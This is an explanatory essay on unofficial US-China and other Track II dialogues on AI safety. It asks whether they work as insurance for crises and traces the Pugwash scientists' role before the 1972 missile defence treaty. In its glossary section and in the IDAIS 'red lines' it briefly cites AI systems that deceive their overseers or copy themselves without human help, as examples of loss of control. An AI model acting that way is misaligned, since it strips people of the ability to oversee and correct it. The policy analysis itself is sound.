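# Unofficial AI safety dialogues as insurance against future crises

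## What are unofficial AI safety dialogues, and why call them insurance?

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are meetings where scientists, scholars and former officials from rival states, mainly the United States and China, discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything. They talk about AI systems that escape human control, terrorists who might use AI to make a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure, and the part AI might play in a war between the two countries. The longest-running dialogue began in 2019, and private foundations pay for much of the work.

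Supporters argue, among other things, that these dialogues work like insurance. Every year, somebody pays a modest sum and some busy people give up their time to keep a set of contacts usable in case an AI accident alarms two governments, or two governments that had refused to discuss AI decide to start. If that is right, a dialogue can be worthwhile even though most of its meetings produce no visible results.

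### Three tracks, and a blurred line

Diplomats sort talks between states by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between scientists, scholars and former officials of different states, who have no power to commit a government. They may well have friends in office, but others understand them to be speaking in a personal capacity, as Guest, Aird and Heide explain in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023). Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend too, usually in a private capacity. In August 2026, for example, representatives of Chinese government agencies met think-tank researchers and American participants in Beijing for the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

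Governments put up with Track II, and sometimes welcome it, because it carries no political risk for them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of the AI dialogues, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep total deniability. They can adopt or reject any idea that comes out of the talks.

In practice, Track II and Track 1.5 are hard to tell apart. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, therefore finds the term "Track 1.5" of little use. He says Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Each side expects the other to brief its government afterwards, and official observers sometimes sit in on nominally pure Track II meetings. One American participant assumed that someone on the Chinese side was always collecting information, but did not mind because Chinese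 intelligence would get the message to Beijing faster. Guest and his co-authors expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American ones, which limits what the Chinese participants can say and affects how others should interpret it. They see a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

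Participants' close ties to the state help with what scholars of diplomacy call transfer, the passage of ideas or information from unofficial participants to policymakers. But a government that gives permission to attend can also withdraw it, and may do so during the very crisis the dialogue was meant to insure against.

### The main AI channels

The oldest regular AI channel is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Colin Kahl, a former US under-secretary of defence, said at Brookings (2025) that the two have convened this dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In a prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, counts twelve rounds and delegations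 of nearly 40 experts. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue, and neither government contributed. Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) instead bring together mostly senior computer scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed. Unlike the Brookings-Tsinghua group, which works mostly in private, the IDAIS scientists publish statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human help or that help build weapons of mass destruction. They also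 presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings.

INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association hold a third set of talks, on AI and biology. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a closed-door meeting in Thailand in May 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, named autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command and control as subjects. Scott Singer, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's China AI Initiative, also convenes Track II dialogues between US and Chinese AI experts, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026).

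Other efforts are smaller and newer. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings between Chinese and European experts that Tsinghua's centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held in 2024 and 2025. Some contact is a single trip. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China as researchers to discuss the loss of human control over AI, about two weeks before the presidents of the two countries met in Beijing in May 2026.

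The number of such channels depends on the definition used. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, keeps a database of them. *The State of AI Safety in China*, which it published in May 2024, listed eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. Unofficial dialogues of every kind between the United States and China alone numbered at least 40. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported that Concordia's count had reached twelve by September 2026. The earlier figure includes Track 1.5 dialogues and Kimmel refers only to Track II, so the rise from eight to twelve is only a rough indication of growth. Concordia's 2024 report also found that the participants were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with few academic scientists, people from AI companies, or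 specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. That mix would be a weakness in an emergency where the central question was technical.

### The argument in five premises

Different writers supply different parts of the insurance argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An emergency or an opening may come at a time nobody can predict. An emergency here is a sudden event, such as an AI accident or a feared attack, in which rival governments need information from each other within hours or days. An opening is a period in which governments that had refused to talk about a subject become willing to.
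2. Official channels may then be closed, or the officials who use them may lack the expertise.
3. Contacts, trust and a shared vocabulary take years to build, so nobody can produce them on the day.
4. These things survive until somebody needs them, and people can use them then.
5. Keeping them is cheap.

A channel's readiness is the contacts, trust and vocabulary it has at a given moment. Its premium is the money and participants' time needed each year to keep it running.

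Ruhl comes closest to stating the whole argument in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*. He lists seven ways unofficial talks might do good, and two of them are forms of insurance, though he doesn't call them that. One is "hedging against political change". He imagines that official and unofficial talks both make progress for two years, and then the American president loses an election to someone with no interest in talking to rivals. The unofficial dialogue continues, perhaps with some of the officials who have just lost their jobs, so when the old president's party returns to power four years later, the diplomats do not have to start over. The other is a crisis backchannel. Participants could pass information at a meeting or telephone someone they had got to know over several years of meetings. If one country's intelligence agencies believed the other was about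 to train an extremely powerful AI system, Ruhl writes, scientists could ask their counterparts whether this was true and whether the work was safe.

Both stories depend on several things going right. The hedge fails if the uninterested president also obstructs unofficial contact, and Ruhl concedes that some administrations may make Track II talks with China difficult to hold. In the backchannel example, a scientist would have to answer candidly about what could be a secret national project, in a country where they needed permission to attend the dialogue. Ruhl also writes from a funder's point of view. Founders Pledge has made or advised on grants to the Brookings, Carnegie and INHR dialogues, and it recommends support for IDAIS. He discloses this and says he has only partly validated his own list.

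Li wants Chinese and American scholars to keep working together on AI so that "when political conditions shift, the groundwork will already be in place". He thinks policy cooperation between Washington and Beijing on AI has collapsed, but says research cooperation has grown, with scholars on both sides still producing definitions, risk assessments and joint statements. He attributes the survival of research cooperation partly to its independence from governments. Cooperation on climate change depended on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Donald Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, by contrast, survived a pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of US administration.

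Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis occurs. They wrote after a summit in September 2026 that ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for a line for reporting AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also want the two countries to develop communication channels before a crisis requires them. Both pieces support the premise that habits of communication take time to form, but the channels they discuss are between governments. A reliable official line, staffed by people who understood AI, would reduce the need for an unofficial one.

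For now there is some reason to doubt that official channels will be enough. Kimmel recalls that during the spy-balloon incident of 2023 the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. He adds that much of the expertise on AI risk in both countries sits outside policy circles, in companies, universities and think tanks. Edelman said that officials cannot spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write a 50-page study on every question.

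It has also been hard to predict when official talks will become possible. In an essay covering events up to March 2026, Li acknowledged that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation under the second Trump administration. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping announced that official AI talks would resume.

The argument needs official channels to fail in a crisis and unofficial ones to survive it, and these premises are in tension because the same governments influence both kinds of channel. A channel's closure risk is the chance that the crisis it was kept for also shuts it, and trust between participants can't remove that risk. Transfer is the other weak premise. Li himself observes that the Americans who attend Track II dialogues and the analysts who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. Contacts can survive for years and still be useless in a crisis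 if nobody in government listens to the people who hold them.

### Insurance against disaster, option on a good chance

Writers on the subject often use the word "insurance" to make two different claims without distinguishing them. Insurance in the strict sense pays out when something bad happens, and a backchannel would work this way if it calmed a false alarm about an AI attack. The second claim is closer to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Ruhl's four-year hedge and Li's groundwork are options in this sense because they would let governments move quickly if a good opportunity came. Option value is the value of being able to act later, even if nobody ever does. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) used this language about talks between the governments themselves, writing that dialogue on AI governance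 "creates optionality".

Ruhl gives a historical example of the option, taken from the historian Niall Ferguson. Henry Kissinger went to several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s while he was out of power. Through those contacts he travelled to Prague, where in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech with ties to intelligence, told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger was national security adviser and could try for one. Ruhl doubts that Pugwash made the difference, since Kissinger might easily have reached the idea alone. But the case illustrates how someone could learn something in an unofficial setting and use it years later in an official one.

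The two claims need different tests. In an emergency, the participants have hours or days, relations are at their worst, and the channel is most likely to be closed. Success depends on whether a particular person picks up the telephone and whether a minister believes the answer. An opening may last for months, and closure is much less of a concern because governments want to talk. Draft proposals, agreed definitions and people who know the other side's concerns are then more useful than a telephone number. A channel's success in openings is therefore weak evidence that it would work in an emergency.

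Even for emergencies, the comparison with insurance is loose. The funder of a dialogue has no contract that guarantees a payment after a disaster, as an insurance customer does, and nothing the participants do would compensate for the damage. At best, they would make the disaster smaller or less likely to spread.

### How this differs from reducing risk now

Most arguments for AI dialogues concern their benefits in the present. Guest and his co-authors hope the meetings will make the people who build and govern AI systems more concerned and better informed about safety, so that they make better decisions. They also hope the meetings will help lead to deeper cooperation, such as treaties. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that joint statements from Track II meetings have already informed official negotiations.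 Of the seven mechanisms Ruhl describes, he thinks the strongest argument for Track II is also a present benefit, that it brings neglected dangers to the attention of several governments at once. He ranks this above both the hedge and the backchannel.

In principle, anyone can check such claims by looking for a changed policy or a company that tests its models differently. Readiness is harder to check. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in the podcast with Edelman that some rounds seem to make no progress and then productivity jumps. That may well be true, but it also means that the organisers of a dialogue with no results can always say that it will prove useful later. Edelman said that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake. To be more than an excuse, the insurance claim needs evidence that participants still answer one another between meetings, that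 they can still reach people in power, and that older channels of the same kind proved useful after long quiet periods.

The two aims can also conflict. Guest and his co-authors note that inviting new participants each time creates more relationships, while inviting the same people again creates stronger ones. An organiser who wants to spread concern about AI risk would tend to favour new participants and public statements. Someone building a backchannel would want the same few people back every year, even if they had nothing to announce.

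A single dialogue can serve both purposes, as the Brookings-Tsinghua organisers intend theirs to. If its present results justify the expense, a funder gets the readiness at no extra cost and doesn't need the insurance argument. The argument matters mainly when a dialogue has produced little this year and a funder has to decide whether to pay for the next one.

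## What do the dialogues keep ready, and how long does it last?

A funder deciding whether to pay for another year of dialogues needs to know what would be lost if the meetings stopped. Contacts, trust and vocabulary fade at different speeds and for different reasons.

### Contacts

A useful contact is someone on the other side who will answer a call and still knows people in government. Organisers build these contacts mainly by bringing the same people back. At an event in January 2025, Brookings described its dialogue with Tsinghua as a series of meetings between consistent teams, held in person in third countries and by video during the pandemic.

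Much of the work happens outside the formal sessions. Nearly every organiser and participant whom Christian Ruhl interviewed for Founders Pledge stressed the importance of meeting in person, and some said the real progress happened "at the bar". Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the sessions and speak more candidly afterwards. Participants all expect one another to brief their governments, but Ruhl argues that after a private chat they can choose what to report. Formal sessions, he says, are easy for governments to monitor, and participants have to put the official position on record. Video calls leave little room for private chats and are easier to eavesdrop on, so the pandemic rounds were probably better at maintaining old contacts than at creating new ones.

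Participants leave with phone numbers and sometimes friendships. They also learn who matters on the other side by watching who speaks first, who defers to whom, and whether an eminent scientist who worries about safety is respected or ignored. They can notice these things even if nobody tells them the truth. Later, they can use their contacts to let the other side know that their own government has become receptive and that the time is right for an official approach. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Ruhl cites, found that Soviet and American scientists did this during the Cold War.

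The link back into government usually runs through former officials. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, one of them says that former officials can go to their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". This link is fragile because the old colleagues retire or lose their posts, and after a change of party the new officials may see their predecessors as opponents. An American participant who still has a close contact in Beijing can then have nobody in Washington to brief.

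### Bridging a presidential term

In Ruhl's hedge, unofficial talks outlast a president who has no interest in talking to rivals, so contacts might have to last at least four years. When the other party returns to power, its diplomats need to know what each side offered at the last official meetings, what it refused and why. Some of that is in the files, but much of it is in people's memories. Ryan Hass of Brookings, for instance, remembers the only official AI meeting of the Biden years as "shambolic", because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. A new negotiator would want to know that but is unlikely to find it in a communiqué.

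Turnover can break many of the personal contacts within four years. Suppose a tenth of each delegation leaves every year and nobody replaces them. After four years, about 66% of the original members remain on each side, but both people remain in only 43% of the original pairs. If a fifth leave every year, the figure is 17%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why an active dialogue is more useful than an old list of telephone numbers: it can recruit newcomers while the veterans are still there to introduce them.

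The dialogues are also less reliable as insurance when their participants come mostly from one party. Ruhl observes that some dialogues lean slightly liberal, possibly because of who chooses to take part. A delegation full of one party's former officials has its best access when that party is in power, and in Ruhl's scenario the delegation goes four years without that access. He recommends including people from the right, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. He also warns organisers to make clear that they do not speak for the government, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations a crime.

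Events since 2019 have only partly matched Ruhl's example. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue outlasted two changes of president. Official AI talks stopped after one meeting under Joe Biden, in May 2024. Two years later Trump agreed to resume them, though he might have seemed the president least likely to do so. In Ruhl's example, the opening came later and from a Democrat. An organiser who wants to be ready for an opening therefore always needs people with access to both parties.

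### Letting a contact lapse

If contacts could last without upkeep, a funder might pay for a few years of meetings, stop, and revive the group when somebody needed it. Research on professional networks suggests this plan is more reasonable than it sounds.

In *Dormant Ties*, Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011) asked 224 executives on business courses in the United States and Canada to seek advice on an important work project from two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one distant. Of these executives, 129 completed surveys comparing the advice with what they got from people they were already consulting. Formerly close contacts gave more useful knowledge than current close ones, and in less time. The former contacts had learned new things in the meantime, while much of the old trust and common outlook remained. Levin and colleagues found no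 difference between contacts silent for three years and those silent for longer.

On this evidence, a strong relationship can survive a gap as long as a presidential term. That supports the claim that contacts last, but it weakens the case for paying to maintain them every year.

The comparison with diplomacy has limits. The executives could choose from a large pool of old acquaintances and had no reason to pick people they had fallen out with, whereas in an AI emergency, perhaps only two or three people in the other country would know the answer. The executives also had about a month, didn't need a government's permission to call, and didn't ask about state secrets.

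Even in business, attempts to revive an old contact sometimes fail dramatically, as Rondi, Levin and De Massis found in *The Reconnection Process*. They conducted 71 interviews in the textile district of northern Italy, then ran an experiment with American workers. To reconnect successfully, the two people have to remember each other, catch up, and see their relationship in the same way. One Italian manager vowed, after an old contact's request, never to speak to the man again. An American scientist who called Beijing after five years of silence to ask whether a secret training run was safe would risk a similar reception.

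Lapsed contacts are therefore more useful for an opening than for an emergency, because people have months to catch up during an opening but may have only an afternoon in an emergency. Levin and colleagues set their threshold at three years because they thought people who met every year or two, as at an annual conference, still had an ongoing relationship. If so, one meeting a year may be enough to keep contacts alive, and organisers who want to hold three need another reason for the additional meetings.

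### Trust

Dialogues can create trust in a person without creating trust in that person's government. R. David Edelman told Brookings that its dialogue with Tsinghua rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that the two governments do not trust each other on AI. Ruhl, crediting Oliver Guest, also distinguishes trusting that someone's information is accurate from trusting that they mean no harm. For example, a Chinese scientist may mean well but still be wrong because her government has told her nothing.

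Ruhl describes the value of trust in Bayesian terms. Trust affects both what people believe beforehand and how much new information changes their beliefs. Suppose an American official thinks a damaging AI incident is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. A Chinese scientist then calls an American colleague and says it was an accident. If the official believes there is a 90% chance she would say this after an accident and a 30% chance she would say it after an attack, her call raises his estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%. If he believes her government would make her say it in either case, his estimate stays at 50%, even if her colleague likes her very much.

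Participants in the talks DefenseScoop covered ran into this problem in a role-play in which a faulty algorithm caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players quickly recognised that, between the United States and China, neither side would believe it was an accident. Good relations among the participants could not fix that. The group went on to work on standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents, which would give a sceptical government something to check.

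Many organisers and funders nevertheless justify dialogues by "intergroup contact theory", the idea from social psychology that contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis that Ruhl quotes found that more contact was associated with less prejudice, but the mean correlation of -0.215 accounts for less than 5% of the variation between people. The analysis found larger effects where the measures were better. In a 2016 review of the experiments, Marianne Bertrand and Esther Duflo also concluded that contact works.

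Ruhl still declines to rely on the theory. He has doubts about how many of the studies measured prejudice and about the reliability of published social psychology in general. His more important objection is that the theory grew out of research on racial prejudice in settings such as student dormitories. Governments may quarrel because their interests conflict rather than because their citizens are prejudiced, and nobody knows how a change of heart in 20 experts would spread to a country. He is right to leave the theory out, and another reason to do so is that people who agree to spend a week with their rivals are unlikely to be the most hostile members of either group.

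Meetings can also reduce trust. The anonymous former official quoted by DefenseScoop recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected, he asked what the consequence would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Ruhl counts a loss of trust as useful information if the other side is untrustworthy, but it also badly weakens the backchannel.

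Personal trust is probably the hardest of the three assets to keep when staff change. A retiring participant can give her successor her notes and address book, but the successor has to earn the trust of the people in it.

### Vocabulary

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the best-documented attempt to keep a shared vocabulary ready for a crisis. Its teams first met in October 2019 and soon noticed that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions. The talks that DefenseScoop covered had the same problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, said the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. The Chinese word for what Americans called a "system" might translate as "platform".

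The work was slow. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams discussed their first six terms at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024. They decided that each side would set out its own country's definition, drawing on government documents where it could, and that they would compare the two rather than look for a compromise wording. They published the first glossaries that August. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side. One more term followed in January 2026.

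Yaqi Li counted twelve rounds, but the total had reached 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The dialogue continued after Trump's return, but apparently at a slower pace. The teams met three times in the year after the ninth round, but only twice in the 16 months after the twelfth.

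The table condenses three pairs of definitions. The American ones come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese ones come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
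| Autonomous weapon | Once active, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it. | Some are acceptable and some are not. An unacceptable one is lethal, runs its whole mission without human intervention, has no means of termination, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human prediction. |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful. They have proper training and a weapon designed and tested for effective control. | This is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. |
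| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. | A system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |

A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled by its operator is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it falls outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons, which requires all five features. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without further discussion, the Americans might think they had banned much more than the Chinese did.

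The third pair could matter most in an emergency. Under the Chinese definition, a system that fails to do what its makers intended is out of control, even if they can switch it off. The same Chinese heading also covers a different danger, that terrorists will use AI to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. An American who heard from Beijing that a laboratory had "lost control" might imagine a system escaping human command when the caller meant a malfunction or a security breach. Someone who had worked on the glossary would know to ask which of these the caller meant.

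The exercise also produced a definition of loss of control for AI that was new, at least in China. Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese literature, so he put one together from a government framework and other sources. Tsinghua CISS posted it on 20 January 2026, the day Brookings added its latest term.

Yaqi Li, in China Focus, calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology. That is generous, since much of the American half consists of quotations from Pentagon manuals and other government documents. He also admits that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the US standards agency's work. If officials have never read the glossary, its value in a crisis depends on whether the people who wrote it are involved in the response.

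### How quickly the terms go out of date

Military vocabulary ages slowly, and the definition of an unmanned system that the American experts took from a 2004 document is still useful. Their AI terms have aged much faster. The glossary has technical entries for machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, but none for large language models or AI agents, which now cause much of the concern. It also has no entry for "frontier model", although Li cites the term as an example of the glossary's precision.

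The term "agent" shows the difficulty, because CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, lists three meanings for it, depending on whether the subject is AI in general, reinforcement learning or language models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, expects to update its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) semi-regularly. Brookings calls its glossary a living document whose definitions will need further elaboration. Its team added ten terms in the 17 months after publication, but these were mostly about risk and escalation and did not fill the gap in its coverage of newer systems.

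Politics can make a term outdated even faster than technology can. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024. Before it was published, Trump had revoked one of the most important American documents, Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration had begun avoiding the word "safety". By June 2025 it had removed the word from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. A Chinese participant who had spent five years learning to discuss "AI safety" with Americans now had to find out which Americans still used the phrase.

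Some terms have never had a settled meaning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that American bills, a European code of practice and company policies use "loss of control" without a shared understanding that policymakers could act on. Governments also have reasons to prefer certain words. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" puts Silicon Valley at the centre of the discussion, while the Chinese phrase "global public good" supports China's case against leaving governance to a few nations.

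A glossary of AI terms probably needs a thorough revision every year or two, so if a dialogue stopped meeting, its glossary would soon be obsolete. Knowledge of why the two sides differ should last longer. China Daily reported that Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow in the dialogue, told an audience the point was to understand "why we define things differently". For example, China is reluctant to ban whole classes of autonomous weapons because it wants to protect legitimate defence, and that concern is unlikely to change with the next generation of AI models.

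### Why the contacts outlasted the freeze of 2025

In early 2025 the United States revoked Biden's order and refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich two days after the refusal, and other unofficial meetings followed in Shanghai and elsewhere. Li gives three reasons why these contacts survived a freeze when US-China climate channels had not. First, the technical risks threaten both countries. Second, AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so researchers do work that no official body does. Third, former colleagues now hold posts across many institutions, so they could keep in touch even if one dialogue closed.

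The first reason also applies to climate change, which threatens both countries too. The second has weakened, because more than 100 experts now contribute to an International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio. The third is more persuasive, but most of the institutions Li names are Western, and only Concordia AI is in Beijing. If China restricted contact, the network would have few other channels into the country.

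Li also compares climate channels between governments with AI contacts between private experts, which is not a like-for-like comparison. The official AI talks fared no better than the climate ones. The unofficial contacts seem to have survived because they did not need a government sponsor.

That kind of independence protects a dialogue when a government loses interest. In 2025 Washington turned away from AI governance, but the experts could still travel and meet, and Beijing still let its scholars attend. The freeze therefore tested whether the contacts could survive neglect, but not whether they could survive a government that wanted to stop them.

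## Did Pugwash scientists help bring about the 1972 missile defence treaty?

The AI dialogues are too recent to show whether years of contact change what governments do. The best-studied older case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Soviet and American scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash Conferences since 1957 and arguing about missile defence since January 1964. If the meetings helped produce the treaty, it came 15 years after the first conference and eight years after the arguments about missile defence began.

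American scientists almost certainly changed the minds of some Soviet colleagues, but it is much less certain that those colleagues persuaded their government. *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's 1999 history of the scientists and peace campaigners who tried to influence Moscow, makes the fullest case that they did. Rani Martin reviewed the case in 2022 while researching whether philanthropists should fund Track II diplomacy, and she was more cautious. She took most of her evidence from Evangelista's book, so the points on which they agree are not independent findings.

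### How Pugwash began

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded Pugwash in Britain when the public was alarmed about fallout from nuclear tests. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference in 1957. Twenty-two scientists came, four of them from the Soviet Union. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other.

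Both governments were wary of Pugwash. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegation said. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing two-way contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

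Large international conferences were a poor setting for a long technical argument between two countries. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the idea of a smaller Soviet-American group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The group took almost four years to arrange. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive, two American chairmen tried to organise it in 1961 and 1962. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, then obtained money from the Ford Foundation in 1963. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation.

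What became known as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group first met for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. The talks were off the record and included missile defence among their subjects. The group met irregularly until 1975, after which the Ford grant ran out.

The first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, four years before the Soviet Union first intercepted a ballistic missile, and nobody set up Pugwash to limit missile defences. This supports the insurance argument, because people who had got to know each other over one danger could use the relationship when another arose.

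### The argument against defending cities

Soviet leaders saw missile defence as obviously good. *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev 2023), the memoirs of a Soviet diplomat who worked on the question, sums up their position as "defense is good, offense is evil". Nikita Khrushchev boasted to visiting American editors that his country had a missile that could "hit a fly in outer space" (Time, *Defense*).

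The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann thought that missile defences could never really protect a population because an attacker had so many ways to defeat them. But he argued that they could still do harm. Military planners on the other side would fear that the defences might weaken their retaliation, so they would build more missiles. And in a crisis, each side would be more tempted to strike first.

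The second, less obvious danger is that missile defence is worth most to the country that strikes first, and both governments know it. To take invented numbers, suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 200. In an all-out attack, 800 warheads get through, so the defence is close to useless. But suppose one country strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads on the ground. The other has only 200 left to retaliate with, and the attacker's interceptors might stop them all. Without interceptors, those 200 would destroy the attacker's cities, which is a good reason not to attack.

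The first danger, which follows from the same numbers, is an arms race. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate can add a few hundred warheads, probably for less than the other side's interceptors cost. The other side then has to decide whether to buy more interceptors, when both have already spent a great deal without becoming safer.

Soviet scientists had particular reasons to find the American argument about interceptors unconvincing. The Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. An officer who planned on that basis could accept the whole argument and still conclude that he needed more interceptors.

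### From "completely crazy" to "not so crazy"

The argument did not originate at Pugwash. Gell-Mann recalled in *Woods Hole; working on classified problems* that he and other American scientists had become convinced that defending cities was a poor idea while he was doing secret work on its strategic effects. He then helped take the argument to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, which opened on 27 January 1964. His co-authors were well connected. Jack Ruina had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Carl Kaysen had just left the White House, where he had been deputy to the national security adviser.

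The three gave their paper to the Soviet delegation first, out of courtesy, and met them for breakfast the next day. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann described a silent meal at which most of the Soviet scientists seemed afraid to speak. Then Millionshchikov, who led the delegation, told the Americans that their paper was "completely crazy". He said people in Moscow recognised him and asked what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that a government that refused to defend its people would not get a single vote at the next election.

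The study group met in Cambridge that June. Later that summer, Gell-Mann was sitting alone in the cafeteria at a physics conference in Dubna, in the Soviet Union. He recalls in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that he noticed a portly man going from table to table, looking for someone. It was Millionshchikov, who had no role at the conference. He asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper, said "it's not so crazy", and left. Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had come to Dubna only to deliver that message.

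Gell-Mann told these stories more than 30 years later, and he wasn't always reliable about dates. In the same interviews he dated a June 1967 summit to 1965. But the conference proceedings contain a paper on missile defence by Ruina and Gell-Mann. Martin also found that two American scientists who met Millionshchikov before and after his change of mind credited it to the informal meetings in between. Millionshchikov's initial ridicule of the idea may not have been entirely sincere, since he was head of the Soviet group and was defending his government's position in front of his own delegation. But he later sought out an American to tell him the idea had merit.

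There is less evidence about other Soviet scientists. *Arms Control Physics*, a 1989 account by the American physicist von Hippel, names Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as another who changed his mind. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, published in Physics Today, a group of Soviet scientists wrote in 1983 that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. They were writing to ask whether American scientists still believed this after Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" speech, so they had a motive to remind the Americans of their earlier role. They dated the persuasion to the late 1960s, which suggests it took several years and many conversations.

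The Soviet scientists might have changed their minds without meeting any Americans, because the idea of limiting missile defences was available in print. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (1965) recommended a moratorium of at least three years on deploying them. Evangelista found Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash but came to oppose the technology through their own thinking and by reading American arguments, though he thought they were unusually independent people.

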